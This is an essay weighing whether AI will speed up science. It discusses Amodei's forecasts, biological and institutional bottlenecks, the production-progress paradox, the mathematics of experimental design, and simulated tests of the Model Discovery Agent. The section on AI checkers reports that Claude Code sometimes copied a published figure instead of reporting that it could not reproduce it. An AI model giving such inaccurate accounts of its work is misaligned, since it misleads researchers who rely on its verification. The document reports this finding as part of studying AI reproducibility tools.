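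These readers are right that Amodei doesn't prove the bottlenecks would remain, but their robots would save time only on handling samples. Human cells divide about once a day, so an experiment that needs ten divisions takes about ten days even if a robot works around the clock.

### Objections from biology

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, shares Amodei's hopes but argues in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024) that experiments have to get faster and measurements better first. McCarty points out that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology experiments, can take a week. Biologists also struggle to predict the results of simple experiments. They can't tell whether a plant gene will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40 percent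 died as newborns, while the rest appeared normal.

Existing data may also leave out what matters. McCarty describes glycoRNAs, RNA molecules with sugars attached, which biologists had never seen because their methods filtered them out. He also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. An AI that received only the measurements would have had little chance of identifying the gasket as the cause.

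Some of these limits can loosen. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, but *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, does so in 9.4 minutes, so switching species could roughly halve the time spent growing bacteria. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per base, or letter, in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020. At that price, the DNA for a protein of 1,000 amino acids, which needs 3,000 bases, costs about $300. McCarty thinks another hundredfold fall in price would be among the best ways to speed up experiments. He thinks biologists could make such improvements without AI, but would probably make them faster with it.

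Amodei and McCarty disagree mainly about what has to come first. Amodei says critics wrongly think of AI as a way to analyse data, whereas he has in mind a virtual biologist that also runs experiments and invents new ways to measure. McCarty replies that new tools come from a deeper understanding of cells, which AI cannot gain without better data. But some tools need little such understanding. Expansion microscopy, which McCarty praises, relies on a gel that swells, and its inventors did not need a model that could predict how a cell behaves. AI could plausibly help with such tools before anyone has the data for a simulated cell.

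Amodei's proof of principle is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) points out that AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a large, well-organised collection of shapes that biologists had already measured. No such collection exists for cancer. Researchers usually destroy a cell when they measure its contents, so they cannot follow the same cell as a tumour evolves. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that AI can learn from plentiful measurements, but weaker evidence that it can speed up research where measurements do not yet exist.

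### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei repeated the same definition of powerful AI in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still expected such systems within a few years and possibly that year, according to the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they were likely if AI kept improving at its current pace for another year or two. By his account, then, the 5 to 10 years in his forecast had not yet begun, so slow progress so far cannot refute it. But he has conceded, in a post quoted by Transformer, that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

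In the interview with Patel, Amodei also speculated that clinical trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the time needed to demonstrate it. Late-stage trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent for all diseases. Yet researchers still have to follow thousands of patients for three to five years, until enough fractures have occurred.

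Amodei puts more weight on regulation in the June essay. He writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he worries that regulators will slow down what AI makes possible. He suggests that AI simulation could soon replace some steps, such as testing for toxic effects in several animal species, and asks regulators to decide in advance what evidence they would accept. In his 2024 forecast, he assumed that a drug would take about one year from start to finish, with time for a few attempts. At seven to eight years each, at most one attempt would fit into a period of 5 to 10 years.

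## The view that measurement and institutions set the pace

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of the limits that slow research. Other researchers expect these limits to last longer, and think AI will speed up science only modestly or may even slow it down.

The case for this view combines three claims that people often treat as one: experiments take time, institutions take time, and a model that predicts well may explain nothing. More capable AI would affect each differently. For example, it cannot make a mouse age faster, but a university could shorten an approval process without using any AI.

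### More papers without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers scientists published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress, by the measures they cite, stayed constant or slowed.

Scientific progress is much harder to measure than the number of papers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from recent decades as about as important as earlier ones. They also cite an analysis showing that 90 percent of Nobel-winning work was less than 20 years old when it won in 1970, but only 50 percent was by 2015. Another study found that a shrinking share of papers are "disruptive", meaning that later authors cite them without also citing the earlier work those papers built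 on. Economists have found that research productivity is falling too.

None of these measures is very good. The number of Nobel Prizes each year is roughly fixed, so a survey of winners cannot show whether important discoveries have become more common. The longer wait for a prize may mean only that committees take longer to recognise good work. The disruption measure does not count AlphaFold as disruptive. A reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter where the essay appeared, also pointed to a paper that attributes the decline to a plotting error. A reply on behalf of Narayanan and Kapoor called the finding preliminary but noted that four other lines of evidence agree with it. The essay argues more confidently that progress has slowed relative to the money and people put in than that it has slowed overall.

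Even if progress is flat, AI's effect on it depends on the reason. Two explanations fit a record of growing output and flat progress. The remaining problems may be harder, so that science needs ever more researchers just to keep up its pace. In that case, millions of AI researchers would help. Alternatively, scientists may publish more papers than anyone can read, so new ideas get lost and authors stay close to well-known work to be safe. AI that makes papers easier to produce would then do harm.

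Narayanan and Kapoor favour the second explanation. They think harder problems can explain at most part of the slowdown, because new tools and new fields keep opening up easier questions. They also cite Chu and Evans, who found that when a field publishes very many papers a year, attention goes to papers that are already well cited. But large fields may also be older, with harder problems left, so this finding does not fully separate the two explanations. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI companies' efforts to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

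Evidence since then shows that AI has increased output. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 2.1 million preprints and other records, found that output rose by 24 to 89 percent among scientists who adopted language models, depending on their field and background. Complex writing used to indicate a better paper, but in papers written with these models it now tends to indicate weaker work.

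Some of the new papers add very little. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), papers that link a single factor to a health outcome in NHANES, an American health survey, became about 47 times as frequent around the time language models spread. Hundreds of them covered the same pairs of factor and outcome. Such papers are easy to produce and often misleading. If researchers tested 1,000 factors that had no real link to a disease, about 50 would pass the usual 5 percent test of significance by chance.

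Papers produced with AI still have to be reviewed. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) reports that publishing volume grew by about 47 percent between 2016 and 2022, while reviewers became less willing to accept invitations. In an economic model in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), editors can infer something about a researcher's quality from how much they produce, as long as papers take a lot of work. When papers take less work, output becomes a less reliable sign of quality, because weaker researchers can more easily imitate stronger ones.

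One reply is that the past growth in papers came from human researchers, who could each read only a small part of what the others wrote. An AI system could read all of it, including neglected papers. Scientists who adopted language models also cited more varied, more recent and less-cited work, which is some evidence for this reply. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people still decide whom to hire and what to fund, and their attention stays limited however much an AI has read.

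### Slow experiments and slow institutions

Much of the delay in biology comes from waiting for living things to grow and for institutions to act. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists the waits in a typical biomedical project. Cells have to grow, breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and in some disease models the animals have to age before they show anything useful. Institutions add further waits. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if it succeeds at all. Ethics committees have to approve work on people and animals, lawyers at different universities have to agree on who may use which data, and revisions for a journal can take years.

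Recruiting patients for a study of a rare disease may take years because few people have the disease, or because hospitals have no good way of finding and enrolling those who do. Better organisation could solve only the second problem.

Blekhman supposes, for illustration, that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project. In a five-year project, that is three months. If AI did this work a hundred times faster, it would take about a day, and the project would still last four years and nine months.

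Duraisamy, who works on turbulence, applies the same reasoning to other fields in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. He divides what slows work on a scientific or engineering problem into five types.

| Bottleneck | Examples | How far AI could help, in Duraisamy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Deep intelligence | Theories, creative leaps, new algorithms | Greatly |
| Routine labour | Cleaning data, writing simple code, repeating standard experiments | Greatly |
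| Experiments and data | Running accelerators, sampling the ocean floor | Partly |
| Infrastructure and capital | Telescopes, laboratories, factories | Little |
| Reward signals and regulation | Safety certificates, peer review, proof that something works | Partly |

If AI can speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

The overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large S becomes. Duraisamy guesses that AI could address about 90 percent of what slows down pure mathematics, which would allow up to a tenfold speed-up. For commercial aviation he guesses 30 percent, which would allow up to about a 1.4-fold speed-up. Engineers would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and convince regulators, and airlines would still have to replace their fleets.

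The formula treats f as fixed, but Duraisamy warns that it may not be. Suppose a project needs three years of thinking and seven years of experiments. If AI made the thinking instant, the project would take seven years, a speed-up of 1.4. If better planning also halved the number of experiments, the project would take three and a half years, a speed-up of 2.9. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to save time by reducing the number of experiments needed, so the formula alone cannot settle their disagreement with Duraisamy.

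Institutional delays are easier to reduce than biological ones. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, kept vets on standby and got its experimental protocols approved in advance, so no experiment had to wait for approval. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, not from AI. It is also evidence that a determined organisation can remove institutional delays, although 24 hours is enough only for experiments with quick results.

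Blekhman wants funders to decide within four weeks and journals to review and publish within two. AI could help by checking forms or drafting contracts, but it can approve a grant or a trial only if people give it that authority. He compares the situation with that of office computers, which the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains came in the late 1990s, after firms had reorganised their work around the machines.

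### Data that people have to organise

Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, go further and argue that the main obstacles to AI in science are social. Both work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and they are as concerned with who benefits from AI as with how fast science moves. They describe four barriers:

- Scientists and machine-learning researchers communicate poorly, and universities give little credit for building datasets.
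- Researchers work on narrow applications instead of computational problems that hold back many fields at once.
- Laboratories keep their data in incompatible formats.
- Computing power is very unequally distributed. Researchers in Africa may wait six days for a round of results that takes 30 minutes in a G7 country.

Their best example of the data problem comes from cancer research. Harmonising nine files from the Cancer Imaging Archive took 329.5 hours over six months, and only 41 fields overlapped across three or more of the files. Much of this work is the kind of routine labour that Duraisamy expects AI to take over, but AI cannot supply a measurement that a hospital never took.

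Data can also be scarce partly because too few measurements have been made. Channing and Ghosh note that a typical cancer genomics study might cover 10,000 genes but only 100 patients. A formula with a separate weight for each gene could fit 100 patients perfectly in infinitely many ways, so better analysis of the same patients could not show which weights are right. Fifty such studies could be pooled to give 5,000 patients, but only if the researchers shared their data and had measured the same things in the same way.

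Scientists have solved this kind of problem before. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, which held seven structures in 1971 and now holds more than 230,000, all in standard formats and open to everyone. In CASP, a regular contest, research groups predict protein structures and judges score the predictions by the same rules. Channing and Ghosh credit these institutions with preparing the way for AlphaFold. The institutions made the data far more useful, but Duraisamy estimates that producing it took about 100,000 years of doctoral students' work.

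### Prediction without understanding

Even with faster experiments and better institutions, scientists may mistake a good prediction for an explanation. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett argue that AI tools encourage this mistake, and warn of a science in which "we produce more but understand less".

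They describe three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, a scientist overestimates how much understanding they have gained from an accurate model. In the earlier example of two proteins, a program could predict B well from A even if A had no effect on B. A biologist who took its accuracy to mean that A affects B might develop a drug that lowers A, then find that B does not change.

In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all the hypotheses there are. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers relied more on asking people what they do, which is easy online, and less on observing their behaviour. The third illusion is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, even though its training data and its developers' choices shape its answers.

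Messeri and Crockett support their argument with psychological experiments. People who searched the internet for explanations overestimated how much they themselves knew, and so did students who answered test questions with help from AI. These experiments show a general human tendency, but they do not measure how often working scientists make this mistake or how much it harms their work.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument from astronomy. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre kept their predictions accurate by adding epicycles, small circles on top of the planets' main circles. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that greater accuracy could never have led them to put the Sun at the centre, and that AI may likewise help scientists keep a wrong theory going for longer. But Copernicus used epicycles too. Prediction errors can also expose a bad theory, as they did for Kepler, if scientists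 respond by looking for another theory instead of adding more parameters.

These arguments don't rule out that a more capable AI could propose a mechanistic model, which scientists could test by checking whether it predicts the results of new interventions. But people might still not understand the model. Messeri and Crockett expect illusions of understanding to persist as AI improves, and perhaps to get worse, because scientists may trust a more humanlike tool more readily.

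The importance of human understanding varies by field. Narayanan and Kapoor recount how the mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that others left the field, even though interesting questions remained. They fear AI could have the same effect elsewhere. They accept that understanding matters less in weather forecasting or materials synthesis, where people mainly want a result that works.

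### Can AI check the work as well?

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI might also help with the bottlenecks that slow science, and they have worked on one of them, checking published results. In 2024 they and their colleagues introduced CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can rerun the code from a published paper and obtain the same results. In *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, they wrote that automated science was not within reach but that AI could save researchers a lot of time on this narrower task.

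The best agent at the time scored 19 percent on the hardest level of the test. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected errors in the test and ran newer agents on it. The best one solved all 39 tasks, and the next four solved 38 each. In a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, people working with an agent finished in less than half the time taken by people working alone.

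Gains this fast strengthen a reader's objection on the Effective Altruism Forum that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts it disputes are about very different future systems. The objection is fair when applied to errors in code, which better AI can find, but weaker when applied to slow experiments or to universities that reward researchers for the number of papers they publish.

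AI checkers also have weaknesses, and one that is inclined to agree with the author is of limited use. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code fully reproduced 78 percent of the papers and Codex 36 percent. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and both agents recognised all ten. But when the agents could also read the published paper, Claude Code's score on these ten tasks fell to 63 percent, because it tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that it could not reproduce it.

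People also could not use the agents' reported confidence to decide which answers to doubt. Nadgir and colleagues found that five agents were right 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32 percent, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Checking also depends on what scientists share. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data and code. In 93 percent of cases, they did not. AI agents can sometimes work without the code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), they reproduced a large share of published social-science results from the text of each paper and its data, and many of the failures were caused by unclear descriptions of methods. Agents still need the data, so journals and funders would have to enforce promises to share it.

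Even a perfect rerun of the code tests only the analysis. If a chemical from a rubber gasket has contaminated the measurements, as in the project McCarty describes, the code will give the same wrong answer every time. To discover the error, someone has to repeat the experiment with different equipment, and the cells will take as long to grow as they did the first time.

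## How many experiments good design can save

The result of Duraisamy's kind of arithmetic depends heavily on whether better planning can halve the number of experiments, cut it a hundredfold or hardly change it. The saving varies with what the experimenter wants to find out. Statisticians have studied the problem since before the 1950s and can calculate the saving exactly for simple cases.

### Measuring what an experiment should teach

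In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the experiment that should provide the most information, given what the scientist already believes. Other methods of choosing experiments already existed, but according to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, this approach gives many of them a more fundamental justification. Lindley borrowed his measure of uncertainty, entropy, from information theory. If a scientist gives each hypothesis m a probability p(m), the entropy in bits is

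H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

A scientist who is certain has an entropy of zero, and one who is torn equally between two hypotheses has an entropy of one bit. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result. As *Optimal experimental design* (2024) shows, this equals the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome, which anyone can calculate from either side:

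gain = H(hypothesis) − H(hypothesis, once the outcome is known)

gain = H(outcome) − H(outcome, once the hypothesis is known)

The second version shows that a good experiment has a result that is hard to predict now, but would be easy to predict for someone who knew which hypothesis was true. A coin toss meets only the first condition, because knowing the right theory of proteins would not help anyone predict it.

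Suppose a biologist studying the same two proteins gives a probability of 1/2 to "A drives B", 1/4 to "B drives A" and 1/4 to "C drives both". The starting entropy is 1.5 bits. The biologist can run only one experiment, and we assume for now that every result is free of error.

| | Force A, watch B | Force B, watch A |
|---|---|---|
| If A drives B | B rises | A stays |
| If B drives A | B stays | A rises |
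| If C drives both | B stays | A stays |
| Chance of a rise | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average entropy afterwards | 0.5 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |

Forcing A is the better choice because it leaves less uncertainty on average. If the biologist forces A, B rises half the time, which settles the question. Otherwise two equally likely hypotheses remain, with an entropy of one bit, so the average remaining entropy is 0.5 bits. If the biologist forces B, A rises and settles the question only a quarter of the time. Otherwise two hypotheses remain with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, an entropy of 0.92 bits, so the average is 0.69 bits.

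Measurement errors reduce the information each experiment gives. If the laboratory confuses "rises" and "stays" 10 percent of the time, forcing A gives 0.53 bits and forcing B gives 0.41. Forcing A is still the better choice, but the biologist needs about twice as many experiments as without errors.

Lindley gave no practical reason for maximising information, but José Bernardo did in 1979, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) presents the criterion in much the same way. Suppose a scientist has to state a probability for each hypothesis and receives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. The expected information gain from an experiment then equals the expected improvement in the scientist's score.

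An experiment can score well on that measure by settling a question whose answer doesn't matter. A doctor who would prescribe the same drug under two hypotheses doesn't need an experiment to tell them apart. Models also contain what *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) calls nuisance parameters, quantities that the model needs but nobody wants to learn about. An experimenter can count only information about the quantities of interest.

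### Thresholds, narrow windows and averages

Good design saves the most experiments when each result can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a protein unfolds, to the nearest tenth of a degree, within a range of 100 degrees. Each test shows whether the protein is folded at one temperature. Testing every tenth of a degree would take about 1,000 tests. If the chemist instead tests the middle of the remaining range each time, ten tests are enough, because they divide the range into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, parts. No planner could guarantee the answer in fewer, because a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information, and picking out one part in 1,000 takes 9.97 bits.

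The ten tests are serial experiments, meaning each must wait for the result of the one before, so the hundredfold saving in tests does not bring a hundredfold saving in time. If a test takes a day and the chemist can run 1,000 at once, testing everything takes one day and choosing tests one by one takes ten. A compromise is to run 62 tests over two days. The first 31, evenly spaced, divide the range into 32 parts, and the other 31 are run the next day within the part that contains the answer. Choosing tests carefully saves time only where equipment, material or money limits how many can run together.

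Good design still saves experiments when a fixed share of the results are wrong. If a tenth are wrong, each test provides at most 0.53 bits, so the chemist needs at least about 19 tests. If 30 percent are wrong, the minimum is about 84. Errors that become more frequent near the threshold reduce the saving more. The share of patients who respond to a drug, for example, usually rises smoothly with the dose, so near the dose at which half respond, a single patient's response is almost a coin toss.

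Rui Castro and Robert Nowak analysed such cases in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (2008). Active learning is the machine-learning term for letting an algorithm choose which examples to ask about. A rough version of the argument takes two steps. At a distance ε from the threshold, the chance of a response differs from 50 percent by an amount proportional to ε, so it takes about 1/ε² tests there to tell which side of the threshold they are on. If the experimenter spreads the tests evenly, only a fraction ε of them fall that close, and the total becomes about 1/ε³. To make the answer ten times more precise, a planner who can choose doses needs 100 times as many tests, and one who spreads them evenly needs 1,000 times as many. Choosing still helps a great deal, but ten tests no longer come close to being enough. (An experimenter who already knows the formula of the curve can also learn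 from distant doses, which narrows the gap.)

Suppose a material conducts electricity only within a narrow window, one part in 1,000 of the range of possible recipes, and shows no sign of it anywhere else. A test almost always fails, and each failure rules out only one possibility. The expected information gain from a test is about 0.011 bits, compared with one bit for the chemist's first test. The search takes about 500 tests on average, whatever order the experimenter runs them in. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) measures this difference with the star number. Roughly, this is the size of the largest set of tests in which, for each test, some rival hypothesis disagrees with a given hypothesis on that test alone. The star number is 2 for a threshold and close to 1,000 for the narrow window. Scientists avoid such searches by finding something else to measure that changes gradually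 as they get closer to the window.

Estimating an average gives a planner even less to work with. As with the falling apples, random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements. If single measurements vary with a standard deviation of σ, bringing the typical error of the average (its standard error) down to ε takes

n = (σ/ε)²

measurements. With σ at 10 units and ε at 1, that is 100, and halving ε raises it to 400. Every measurement is like every other, so intelligence has nothing to choose between.

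An experimenter can still try to reduce σ. Suppose that in a drug trial on mice, the outcomes of littermates have a correlation of 0.5. Giving the drug to one mouse in each pair of littermates and comparing the two halves the variance of the difference, so the trial needs half as many mice. If the noise comes from the instrument, an instrument with half the noise needs a quarter as many measurements. An AI might suggest either change, but these changes reduce the number of measurements only by a factor of two or four, and the square law still applies afterwards.

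### Finding causes among many variables

The protein example had only a few possible causes, but a cell has thousands of genes that may act on one another. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find every causal link among N variables. In their experiments, the scientist randomises a variable, setting its level by lottery so that its usual causes no longer affect it. If a second variable still varies with the first, whatever else the scientist holds fixed, the first directly causes the second. If not, either the second directly causes the first or there is no direct link, and the scientist needs another test to tell which.

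A scientist who can randomise only one variable at a time needs N − 1 experiments for N variables in the worst case. Eberhardt and colleagues note that choosing each experiment based on earlier results cannot reduce this worst-case number.

Randomising many variables at once reduces the number of experiments needed for N variables to about log₂(N) + 1. One way is to give each variable a different binary number. In the first experiment, the scientist randomises every variable whose last digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second-to-last digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other alone. A final round of observation, with nothing randomised, shows which pairs have a direct link. For eight genes, this takes four experiments instead of seven. If the equipment can handle only eight variables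 at a time, the number of experiments falls between the totals for randomising one variable at a time and randomising any number at once.

| Variables | One at a time | Up to eight at once | Any number at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 19 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 319 | 11 |
| 16,384 | 16,383 | 5,119 | 15 |

With 16,384 variables, roughly the number of genes in a mammal, the saving is more than a thousandfold. It comes from both the equipment that can change many genes at once and the plan for using it. In the worst case, even a brilliant planner needs 16,383 experiments if the tool changes only one gene at a time. This fits Amodei's emphasis on tools such as CRISPR. But the worst case assumes that every variable is directly linked to every other. Where most pairs have no direct link, as in many real networks, a planner who reacts to results can finish sooner.

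The proofs also leave out much of what makes biology hard. They assume that no hidden variable drives two of the measured ones, that no effect feeds back on its own cause, and that each experiment shows exactly which variables are independent. Real experiments show this only approximately. Suppose a gene's activity depends equally on 100 others and a biologist randomises all of them at once. Each then accounts for at most 1 percent of the variation, a correlation of 0.1. Detecting that correlation at five standard errors takes about 2,500 cells, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cells, as it does for averages. So the number of experiments may fall to 15, but each one needs more cells.

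### When the right model is not on the list

All these calculations assume that the true model is among the candidates. If it isn't, a planner that maximises expected information gain can go wrong in ways that less careful planning would avoid.

For example, the biologist who has never thought of C becomes certain that B drives A as soon as forcing A leaves B unchanged. Every further experiment then has an expected information gain of zero, because only one hypothesis on the list remains. A biologist following the formula would stop there, even though forcing B would immediately show that the list was missing something.

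A less obvious failure occurs when a planner assumes the wrong shape for a relationship. If the relationship is a straight line, an experimenter can measure its slope most precisely by taking half of the measurements at each end of the range. Spreading them evenly gives about three times the variance, so the two-ended design needs about two thirds fewer measurements for the same precision. But this design cannot test whether the relationship is a straight line. If it rises and then falls, measurements at the two ends may suggest a flat line, and taking more of them will not reveal the bend.

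Scientists guard against this by spending part of the budget on experiments that look uninteresting under their current model. They can also check each result against the prediction and widen the list when the two disagree. Murphy builds the second method into the Model Discovery Agent (MDA).

### How the Model Discovery Agent works

The agent studies a system that it can experiment on but not look inside. Its largest test is ChemBench, a set of 57 simulated enzyme reactions that Murphy took from Kabra and colleagues. The agent must find a formula that predicts a reaction's speed from seven inputs: four concentrations, the amount of enzyme, temperature and acidity.

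1. The agent receives three measurements and a list of nine standard formulas from enzyme chemistry. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, proposes up to 12 more.
2. Ordinary numerical software fits each formula's constants to the data.
3. The agent weighs the formulas by how well they fit, with a penalty for each adjustable constant. With 15 measurements, an extra constant has to reduce the squared errors by about 17 percent to pay for itself.
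4. The agent searches for the experiment on which the formulas disagree most. If two equally likely formulas predict speeds of 2 and 6 under one set of conditions, and 3 and 3.2 under another, it runs the first.
5. The simulator returns a result, and the agent fits and weighs the formulas again.
6. If the leading formula's typical error is too large, the agent asks the language model for six new formulas. The prompt lists those already tried and the inputs with which the remaining errors vary most.
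7. The agent discards the weakest candidates, keeping at most 24, or six when one formula fits well and has more than 90 percent of the weight. Then it chooses the next experiment.

The language model only proposes formulas. The agent weighs them, chooses experiments and makes the final forecasts by calculation.

The agent's measure of disagreement is a stand-in for expected information gain, which would take much longer to compute. When measurement noise is the same everywhere, information gain rises with the variance among the predictions divided by the variance of the noise. In ChemBench, noise grows with reaction speed. The agent ignores this, so it may favour fast reactions where the formulas differ widely but the noise is also large.

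The error check in step 6 is the agent's only protection against a list that doesn't include the truth, and it uses the median error. This prevents a single freak result from triggering a search, but it may also prevent a search after a single revealing result. Kepler's eight-arcminute discrepancy might not have triggered one if the rest of the record had fitted.

### What the agent achieved in simulation

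Murphy tested the agent on four sets of simulated problems and scored it on forecasts for experiments it had not run.

| Benchmark | Systems | Experiments (given + chosen) | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | 57 enzyme reactions | 3 + 22 | Accurate enough to pass in 78 percent of runs, against 16 percent for LLM-AutoSciLab |
| GlucoseBench | 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes | 2 + 4 | Best on blood glucose; about level with simpler statistical models on insulin |
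| NeuronBench | 6 nerve cells with random behaviour | 2 + 8 | Much better than a language model forecasting directly |
| BoxingGym | 7 small problems, from ecology to psychology | 2 or 3 + up to 10 | Better than an agent called Box's Apprentice on some, level on others |

The comparison that produced the enormous ChemBench gap favours MDA in two ways. First, Murphy allowed LLM-AutoSciLab, the system that came with the benchmark, fewer experiments than its developers had used in their tests. LLM-AutoSciLab combines a language model with symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit data, and it tended to overfit when it had few data points. (Murphy corrected one fault in how it chose between formulas, which cut its error about ninefold at ten measurements.) Second, MDA started with nine standard formulas, which were the correct answers to nine of the 57 problems and the building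 blocks of many others.

Most of these results are not evidence about experimental design. On GlucoseBench, the statistical models learned from the same experiments MDA had chosen, so the difference between them and MDA came from better modelling. On NeuronBench, Murphy gave every version of MDA the same experiments and found that the treatment of randomness mattered most. Versions that allowed for random behaviour inside the cell had a fifth to a third of the error of those that did not. In a separate illustration with two candidate mechanisms, a method that ignored this randomness confidently picked the wrong one when the cell was noisy enough. An agent with this flaw would choose experiments based on false beliefs.

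To measure the value of design, Murphy ran MDA on 12 of the ChemBench reactions with chosen experiments and again with random ones. After 15 measurements, 12 of which the agent had selected, the squared error with chosen experiments was 31 percent of the error with random ones (95 percent interval, 13 to 70 percent). With a different statistical method for weighing the formulas, the figure was 13 percent, but that method's forecasts were less accurate overall.

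If squared error fell in inverse proportion to the number of measurements, as it does for averages, cutting it to 31 percent would be equivalent to taking about three times as many measurements. This conversion is rough because the error in these runs can drop suddenly when the right formula replaces a wrong one.

Proposing new hypotheses seems to have mattered more than choosing experiments. When Murphy restricted the agent to the nine standard formulas, it still chose experiments in the same way, but its pass rate at 15 measurements fell by 33 percentage points. The language model's proposals reduced the squared error about 17-fold, compared with threefold for experimental design. These two figures come from different sets of reactions, 57 and 12, so the comparison is only approximate. It suggests that in problems like these, an AI that thinks of better explanations saves more experiments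 than one that only picks better tests.

The best experiments for one reasoner may also be wrong for another. Murphy asked a language model to forecast results directly, without writing a formula. The model did slightly better with experiments it had picked itself than with those picked by MDA. MDA selects conditions that distinguish between formulas, and these may not be the most helpful examples for a reasoner that doesn't use formulas.

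### Where the agent failed

In one ChemBench reaction, the true speed rises as a power of the substrate concentration. After 15 measurements, MDA had settled on a formula in which the speed levels off at high concentrations, and its error was more than twice the limit for passing. LLM-AutoSciLab fitted a power law and passed easily. MDA's nine standard formulas help when one of them fits the reaction, but they can also bias an agent towards standard formulas when none does.

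In BoxingGym's Location problem, the agent measures a signal at points on a map to find three hidden sources. Choosing the points for their information gain did no better than choosing them at random. Murphy also tried a criterion meant to determine both the number of sources and their locations, but it did worse than random. The predicted signal becomes extremely strong next to a source, so slightly different guesses gave very different predictions there, and the agent kept measuring around a single suspected source.

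In another BoxingGym problem, the agent must predict which of six students will answer which of six questions correctly. Each experiment reveals whether one student got one question right. Both MDA and Box's Apprentice made worse forecasts as they saw more answers, and ended up slightly worse than always predicting the average success rate. Eight right-or-wrong answers contain at most eight bits, far too few to estimate the ability of six students and the difficulty of six questions, however well the experiments are chosen. When Murphy built a larger version with 16 students, 12 questions and 150 answers per round, MDA moved step by step to the correct model, in which students have separate abilities in mathematics and English.

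Even when an agent succeeds, it may not have found the true mechanism. Murphy scores only forecasts, because different mechanisms can give the same forecasts for every experiment in the test. In one reaction that combined three effects, MDA passed with a formula that multiplied the correct law by extra factors that did not belong there.

### What would count as evidence from real laboratories

All of Murphy's own tests were in simulators. In ChemBench, noise is 1 percent, every experiment succeeds, and no gasket leaks chemicals into the reaction. Real errors often affect a whole batch of measurements together, so a planner may mistake a difference between Monday's and Tuesday's samples for the effect of temperature.

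Some systems have already run experiments of their own choosing outside a simulator. The team behind the robot scientist Adam reported that experiments on yeast cost less when software selected them than when they were chosen at random. According to Murphy, an agent called auto-psych chose experiments by information gain, ran them on online volunteers, and produced theories of how people judge randomness that fitted the data better than theories from the scientific literature. Another agent, AutoCog, proposed a new rule for how people weigh several cues in a decision, which its developers confirmed in a preregistered test on new participants. The last two results are real discoveries about people, but measuring how many experiments the planning saved would require running the same searches without it.

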